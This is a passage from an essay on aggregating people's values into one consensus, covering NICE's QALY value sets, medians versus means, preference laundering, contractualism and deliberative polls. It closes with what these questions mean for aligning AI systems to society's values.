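| Third person | 0.34 | 0.98 | −0.64 |
| Median | 0.65 | 0.83 | +0.11 |
| Mean | 0.64 | 0.75 | −0.11 |

Two of the three prefer state 1, and the median change from moving to it is a gain of 0.11. But a value set built from medians would score that move as a loss of 0.18 (0.65 − 0.83). Means can't produce this mismatch, because the difference between two means always equals the mean of the differences. The means also favour state 2, but for a reason people can follow, since the third person would lose twice as much as the other two would gain together.

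Devlin and colleagues conclude that evidence alone can't settle the choice. Voting on it would lead to the same regress that Trevorrow and Ajmeri ran into when they let people choose p.

### A value set for each person

Schneider proposes a way to avoid averaging values. Each member of a sample would have a personal value set. A computer would use each set to calculate a treatment's cost per QALY, and the treatment would pass if the result fell within the limit for a majority of the sample. In the example with five people, the £60,000 treatment meets a £25,000 limit for two of them, so it fails, although it costs only £11,111 per QALY when their values are averaged. With a £35,000 limit, it meets the limit for three people and passes.

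People could then see how many citizens hold values that support a decision. Like any majority vote, the method wouldn't account for how strongly people feel. Schneider doesn't expect any health service to adopt the idea soon, partly because it needs so much data.

In *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* (2024), Schneider used an online survey to build a separate value set for each of 874 people, then tested the sets on choices that hadn't been used to build them. The survey asks directly how much each dimension of health matters and how bad each level of it is, so it can produce one person's full value set without a regression over hundreds of people. The sample wasn't representative, so the results can't replace the national value set, but they could show how much disagreement lies behind a funding decision. Running a sample of NICE's past appraisals through a few hundred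 personal value sets would be fairly cheap, and it would show much more directly than another comparison of averages whether any verdicts would change.

### Patients' values or the public's?

Most of the people who supply the values have never been in the health states they judge. Defenders of using the public's values say that the public pays for the health service and that anyone might need it one day. Critics reply that patients know what an illness is like, while healthy people have to guess and often overlook how well people adapt.

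Using patients' values wouldn't always help patients, though. Suppose the public values life with some disability at 0.4 and people who have it value it at 0.7. A cure then adds 0.6 QALYs a year by the public's values but only 0.3 by the patients'. A treatment that keeps disabled people alive adds 0.4 QALYs a year by the public's values and 0.7 by the patients'. A patients' group might reasonably want to use the public's values when it campaigns for a cure and patients' values when it campaigns for life-extending treatment.

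The choice also affects what a QALY measures. Schneider points out that if society's values replace each patient's own, the sum of QALYs doesn't measure how much better off patients feel. That undermines the usual utilitarian argument for the mean. Schneider thinks the value set is better seen as a collective decision about what counts as good health, which is why it matters who takes part. The original British study dropped 399 people, or 12%, because some of their answers were missing, and they may well have differed from the rest.

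The public also answers a different question from the one NICE has to decide. The time trade-off asks people about their own health. When researchers ask how the health service should spend its money on dying patients, many people want it to put quality of life ahead of extra time, according to OHE. The new value set, by contrast, favours extending life. People can want one thing for themselves and another from a public service, so neither answer need be a mistake. NICE tries to allow for some of these wider concerns separately, by multiplying the QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 when a condition is especially severe.

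### The case for a single value set

With one value set, two patients in the same health state count equally, whatever their disease and however effectively charities lobby for them. If NICE used a different set for each disease, companies and campaigners would have good reason to press for the one that favoured their treatment. NICE defends the new set on these grounds. It admits that some groups will lose out but says it can now estimate benefits consistently across conditions.

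Outsiders can also check a value set, as they can any published consensus. They found fault with the England set by examining how its makers had collected and modelled the data. Biz and colleagues could work out which treatments would fare worse under its successor, the UK set, before NICE adopted it. But checking takes time, and eight years passed between the publication of the England set and the adoption of the UK one. During that time, NICE judged new drugs using answers people had given interviewers in 1993.

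Equal treatment here means applying the same weights to everyone, including patients whose own weights would be very different. Someone who can bear pain but dreads losing the ability to walk gets the same score as someone in the same health state who feels the reverse. NICE gives its committees some discretion, and they can accept other measures of quality of life where there is evidence that the EQ-5D doesn't suit a condition. It also plans to brief them on groups that the new values may disadvantage. Using this discretion more helps committees respond to particular patients, but makes it harder to promise that everyone is judged by the same standard.

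## Does an aggregate value system have moral authority?

Even if NICE's interviewers made no mistakes and the new value set gave the exact average of what British adults care about in health, a migraine patient who lost access to a drug could still ask why that average should decide her treatment. She could accept that the average is accurate, so better data wouldn't resolve her objection.

### Counting everyone equally

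One answer is that it does, because people disagree, somebody's values have to guide the decision, and only counting everyone's equally avoids placing some people above others from the start. An official who overrules the aggregate replaces everyone's values with one person's. The patient may dislike the result, but her values counted as much as anyone else's.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) summarises a further argument for equal weights, from Harsanyi. Suppose someone must choose a policy for their society without knowing which member they are, with an equal chance of being anyone. If they are neutral about risk, they will pick the policy with the highest average utility, which is also the policy chosen when everyone's utilities count equally.

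John Rawls used a similar thought experiment and reached a different conclusion. Suppose one policy gives nine people a utility of 10 and a tenth person 0, while another gives all ten people 8. Harsanyi's chooser takes the first because its average utility is higher, at 9. Rawls thought people in this position would protect whoever ends up worst off, so they would choose the second. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that not knowing who you are doesn't settle the choice, which also depends on assumptions about risk and about how to compare people. So the appeal to fairness gives everyone a claim to be considered, but it doesn't determine which formula to use.

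Counting everyone's preferences equally also doesn't ensure that what people want is just. A population might support a discriminatory policy so strongly that the victims' preferences are outweighed, even though they count equally. As Neuman says, the policy's popularity wouldn't make it just.

### Preferences as evidence

Someone who doesn't accept that the aggregate settles moral questions can still treat it as evidence of what would be good for people. This evidence can mislead. For example, people may want a medicine because they wrongly think it works. The usual remedy is to estimate what they would want if they knew more, which is reasonable when the problem is a lack of information.

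Adaptive preferences are harder to deal with. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued that people adjust what they want to what they can get. Women in a place where girls rarely go to school might say that education matters little to them, without being wrong about any fact. An aggregate built from their answers would give education a low weight, a government that followed it would build few schools, and the next survey would produce the same answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that more information can't fix cases like this. Somebody has to judge which influences on people's preferences are legitimate.

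The problem is clearest with hostile preferences. In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (1995) observes that a simple sum of utilities can't distinguish a starving person's pleasure in a meal from a sadist's pleasure in cruelty. The standard remedy is to give people rights, which block certain outcomes whatever the total is. Goodin would rather remove the hostile preferences before adding up the rest, which he calls laundering. If a government gives weight to some people's wish to humiliate others, it disrespects those others even if a right then blocks the outcome.

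Suppose a town must decide whether a small religious group may build a temple. Its ten members would gain 5 units each, sixty neighbours would lose 1 unit each, and nobody else cares. The total is −10, so the town refuses. But if forty of the sixty object only because they dislike the group, and the other twenty are worried about parking, the laundered total, which leaves out the hostile objections, is 50 − 20 = +30. Calculating it requires knowing why each neighbour objects. Votes and rankings don't contain that information, though written reasons like those in the Dutch consultation might. However, once people learn that hostility doesn't count, many who object out of hostility will give parking as their reason instead.

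Goodin argues that much of the laundering can rely on what people themselves want, in reply to the objection that whoever does it imposes their own values on everyone else. Someone may have a craving and wish they didn't. A driver who won't wear a seat belt may have plans that depend on staying alive. Neighbours may be willing to stop meddling in one another's religion if everyone else does too.

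People also filter their own preferences when they decide things together. Anthropologists who observed village meetings in Thailand found that people often voted on public works differently than they had said they would, and that they cared more about the good of the community as the discussion went on. Voters tend to re-elect politicians when the national economy has done well, and they seem to respond more to the country's finances than to their own.

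This reply works less well for people who are proud of hating a minority. Goodin suggests that even a sadist implicitly wants the public to respect other people's dignity, because kicking a man is more satisfying than kicking a dog only if people think a man has greater dignity. This is ingenious, but few bigots would recognise that wish in themselves. A better argument, which Goodin takes from Harsanyi, is that we count people's preferences out of sympathy for them, and sympathy gives us no reason to help anyone cause needless suffering. That seems right, but it is a moral premise that we could not get from any survey.

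The objection is right that a filter contains somebody's values, but leaving it out is also a value judgement, because it gives contempt for the temple's members the same weight per unit as their wish to worship. A filter can also be too broad. Removing every preference about other people's lives would exclude generosity along with bigotry. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses altruistic preferences alongside antisocial ones, which suggests he had this concern in mind.

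The public could also decide which preferences to filter out. Segal and Zhou (2026), in *Aggregating Wrong Preferences*, consider people who refuse to combine their preferences with ones they think are wrong. Such people may still compromise with those who agree that the preferences are wrong but think society should accept them anyway. Segal and Zhou propose two methods that allow for this by aggregating at two levels. Any such method has to guard against a majority that thinks a harmless minority's preferences are wrong.

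### A floor that majorities can't lower

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI developers should aim for people's aspirations instead of their aggregated preferences. They would let local values settle ordinary trade-offs, such as between individualism and collectivism. As a fixed minimum, they want an AI system to be competent and to pursue competence only within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever most people around it prefer.

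Kazeev and Phan's case rests partly on what majorities and large minorities believe. About 30% of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Sex between people of the same sex is a crime in 67 countries. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan see tolerance of corruption as a rational response to bad institutions. People who pay bribes may still want to live in a country where nobody has to, and Kazeev and Phan worry that an AI trained to tolerate corruption would help keep those institutions in place.

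Some of their other evidence doesn't show what people value. They cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but someone could agree with that and be angry about it.

A more serious problem is that the floor doesn't clearly exclude the views that give the strongest reason for having a floor. Parents may legally hit their children in more than 130 jurisdictions. Lawfulness, as the paper defines it, requires predictable and impartial rules, and a court can predictably enforce a law against gay sex. Accuracy would rule out false claims about gay people or the effects of hitting children, but many people would keep their moral views after hearing the facts.

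Kazeev and Phan argue that the floor isn't biased toward the West because each part of it has an external test. Accuracy, for example, can be checked against facts, and competence against results. Values such as gender roles have no such test, they write, so "they must be aggregated". By that reasoning, the floor gives developers little basis for rejecting a majority view that women should be kept at home. To exclude that view, developers would need an openly moral principle such as equal rights, and people could then ask who chose it.

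Critics of aggregation are more convincing when they reply to people who defend it as democratic. Agreement can make a rule legitimate without making it good, and majorities have often backed discrimination. An AI "aligned to aggregate preference" also usually follows the preferences of the people the developer paid to compare answers, so it has a weak claim to represent the public.

### Competing interests and competing opinions

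Two sisters who each want all of an inheritance can fairly split it. But suppose one legislator thinks justice requires executing murderers and another thinks execution is always wrong. Executing every second murderer is halfway between their positions, but it fits neither principle. The state would kill people whom one legislator thinks it must not kill, and spare some murderers for no reason the other legislator can accept.

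Mulligan, in *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making*, describes two ways to think about such disputes. If nobody is right or wrong, the aim is to treat the people who disagree fairly, often through a compromise. If their views can be true or false, we should be concerned for the community that has to live with the decision, and a fair compromise may be bad for everyone.

Compromise can still suit some opinions. If several engineers estimate how noisy a railway will be, the average may well be closer to the truth than most of their estimates. This works because the true noise level lies between their estimates, whereas moral principles may have no sensible halfway point.

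Rabinowicz (2016), in *Aggregation of value judgments differs from aggregation of preferences*, argues that the right aggregation formula depends on whether it combines value judgments or preferences. These can differ within one person, who may think one plan is better overall but prefer another that is better for her.

Suppose a hundred residents rank two sites for a park bench. Ten rank the north end of the park above the south end, and ninety rank them equally. If these rankings are preferences, the Pareto condition (in the version that allows some people to be indifferent) favours the north end, because ten people gain and nobody loses. If they are judgements about which site is better, ninety people have judged that neither is, and it would be odd for the group to conclude that the north end is better.

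Methods that look for the ranking closest on average to everyone's would rank the two options equally, as ninety of the hundred residents do. If the distance between "north is better" and "they are equal" is k, the average distance to the residents' rankings is 0.9k for "north is better" and 0.1k for "they are equal". Rabinowicz (2011), in *Democracy*, proves that, with two options, every measure of distance gives this result whenever most people rank the options equally. He concludes that minimising distance is fine for judgements but unsuitable for preferences.

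This is relevant to the consensus value systems that Lera-Leri and colleagues computed, which also minimise distance but use numbers as well as rankings. Suppose the ten residents score the north end 1 point above the south and the ninety score them equally. With p = 1 the consensus is the median difference, 0, so the ten have no effect, while with p = 2 it is the mean, 0.1, so they break the tie. Someone who chooses p = 1 should be able to explain why the ninety are expressing an opinion rather than a lack of interest.

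The difference matters less when a group only has to pick one option. Rabinowicz notes that even a committee of judges should then choose the north end, because all hundred agree that it is at least as good as the south.

Judgements could also give an aggregate authority that preferences can't, because a group's judgement might be more likely to be right. Condorcet proved this for questions with two answers. If 101 people judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each person has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time when each has a 40% chance. Condorcet thought the argument applied to questions of value, which requires that such questions have correct answers and that people are more likely than not to find them. The history of popular support for discrimination makes it hard to accept that people meet this second condition on every question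 of value.

Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, separates people's interests from their moral preferences and points out that they need opposite kinds of laundering, or filtering. A researcher should keep the self-interested part of someone's preferences to learn what is good for them, but only the impartial part to learn what they think is morally better. An ordinary survey answer or choice between two policies mixes the two parts, so the right filter depends on what the aggregate is for.

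Adler is interested in the theory that moral facts are whatever a group of ideal advisers would prefer if they were rational, well informed and impartial. He asks what follows if even they disagree. If their rankings of three or more options could take any form, only one rule meets a set of conditions similar to Arrow's. It avoids Arrow's impossibility result by leaving some options unranked:

| | First | Second | Third |
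|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | Ramps | Buses | Park |
| Second adviser | Ramps | Park | Buses |
| Unanimity rule | Ramps | Buses and park unranked | |

One dissenter leaves a pair unranked, so with millions of advisers, almost every pair that people argue about would be unranked. Dropping some of the conditions, such as independence, would allow other rules. But if the theory and the conditions are right, a complete ranking of a population's values orders pairs that the moral facts leave unranked, though it could still be a fair way to reach a decision.

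Most of the data in this field aren't moral preferences. In both Schwartz's questionnaire and the time trade-off, people answer questions about themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can produce copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but we still wouldn't know whether they think a chatbot should produce them.

### Agreement instead of addition

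Rawls looked for authority in what people with different values could agree on. In an overlapping consensus, they accept the same political principles, each for their own moral or religious reasons. A Catholic may support freedom of worship because sincere faith must be freely chosen, and an atheist may support it because the state should stay out of religion.

This looks a lot like the spurious unanimity that Mongin warned about, since people agree for different reasons. But Nadia and Piet backed the same traffic plan because they made contradictory forecasts, so their agreement might disappear if they learned the facts, whereas the Catholic and the atheist could know all the same facts and still agree.

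In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel applied this idea to AI. He argued that designers need fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, and that they don't have to discover the true moral theory. He suggested looking for these principles in existing agreement on human rights, in choices behind a Rawlsian veil of ignorance, or in voting and other methods of social choice. For a short list of basic protections, such principles seem a better foundation than an average. But few people would expect to use an agreement on human rights to decide how many months of life a year without migraines is worth.

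Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system follow norms suited to its role, rather than the same aggregate as every other system. The people with a stake in that role would negotiate the norms. In the example of the copyrighted stories, authors could have a veto even though most users would enjoy the stories, because respect for people means taking their claims seriously. For harmful content, developers could ask the people it affects most, or even let the strongest objection decide. A simple count can go wrong here because most people who rate a chatbot's answers may not notice an insult aimed at a small group.

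Philosophers call this approach contractualism. Its appeal is that nobody has to accept a loss just because others gain more in total. But people with vetoes may never agree, which leaves the current arrangement in place and favors whoever benefits from it. Kazeev and Phan add that if the parties hold objectionable values, their agreement may endorse those values.

Negotiating every decision an AI system makes would also be impossible. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests using quicker methods that approximate what people would agree to, and reserving slower ones for cases that deserve them. It treats mutual benefit as the goal of agreement but acknowledges other possible goals, such as finding rules that nobody could reasonably reject. The choice of goal could change the answer. Predicting what people would agree to also doesn't carry the same authority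 as their actual agreement, just as a doctor's prediction that a patient would consent to treatment doesn't carry the authority of her consent.

### What discussion changes

If moral authority comes from agreement, it matters whether discussion leads people to agree. James Fishkin has tested this for decades with deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public learns about an issue, discusses it, and answers the same questions before and after. *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive* (Fishkin, 2025), an interview about his latest book, reports that the evidence shows deliberation can reduce polarisation. Fishkin is the method's best-known advocate, so it helps that other researchers have worked on the data with him.

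In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) used these polls to ask whether discussion makes preferences more nearly single-peaked, meaning that people place the options along the same line. They measured the largest share of people whose rankings fit one line. For Asha, Bram and Carla, that share is two thirds, because the line from safety through freedom to equality fits Asha and Bram but not Carla.

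The share tended to rise after deliberation, especially on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. List and colleagues also found that growing agreement on the answer didn't fully explain the rise. Discussion seems to help people agree on what their dispute is about more reliably than it helps them resolve it.

Shared terms are useful because they make a cycle less likely, but they are far from the agreement that contractualists want. Some critics think even shared terms are a demanding requirement, because people have to see the issue as being about the same thing. Someone who thinks a dispute over wind farms is really about who owns the land may find no place for their view on an agreed line from fewer turbines to more. The gains on little-known issues are also less encouraging for the disputes that people care about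 most.

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues got closer to real agreement with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted statements the group might share, predicted how each member would rank them, and held a simulated vote to pick one. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the model revised it.

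The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Their views often moved closer together, and the result held in an online assembly chosen to reflect the British population. The most successful statements respected the majority's position while including dissenting views. But the human mediators weren't professionals, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI would outperform an experienced mediator.

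People agree more easily on a general statement than on a specific policy. Members of a group may all agree that a town should "balance safety with tradition" but split over whether to close a street. Neuman warns that a calm, moderate answer from a language model can hide that people's judgements form several clusters based on incompatible values. Researchers could check for this by asking each group to vote on a concrete decision after it has approved its statement. If members still disagree as much as before, they agreed on little more than the statement's wording.

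Even if these groups really agreed, the agreement would be only among their members. The migraine patient did not take part, and she might reasonably say that a few hours of discussion by other people doesn't bind her. The best reply is that she could have been picked, that the participants heard the case for patients like her, and that she can challenge the outcome. With a computed average, she could also have been picked if its makers sample at random, and she can challenge the result if they publish their methods, but nobody has had to listen to the case for patients like her.

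### Decisions that come before the data

The researcher Seth Baum has argued that anyone who wants an AI system to follow society's values must first make three decisions: whose values count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. Data can't settle these decisions, because researchers have to make them before they can collect any. For example, people designing a survey on whether children's values should count must first decide whether to include children.

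The British value set depended on all three decisions. Each was defensible, but the decision to interview only adults excluded millions of people who use the NHS.

Each decision also gives someone an opportunity to rig the result. Governments have long rigged elections by stopping some citizens from voting, spreading false information to change what people want, and drawing districts to suit one party. Rigging an aggregate value system would be harder to detect. Someone who wanted Europe to appear more religious could put religiosity ahead by weighting countries equally, without changing any answers in the European Values Study.

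*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) concludes that alignment is a matter of governance as well as engineering, because an AI system is always aligned for someone. The people who commission a system are often not the people who live with its effects. In predictive policing, for instance, the communities most affected by the software usually have the least power to correct it. On this view, a population needs standing institutions through which people can contest how developers set a system's objectives and whose interests it serves. NICE already has some of these, since it consults on its methods and the drug companies' trade association could run its own check of the new values, though a migraine patient would find such a check much harder to do on her own.
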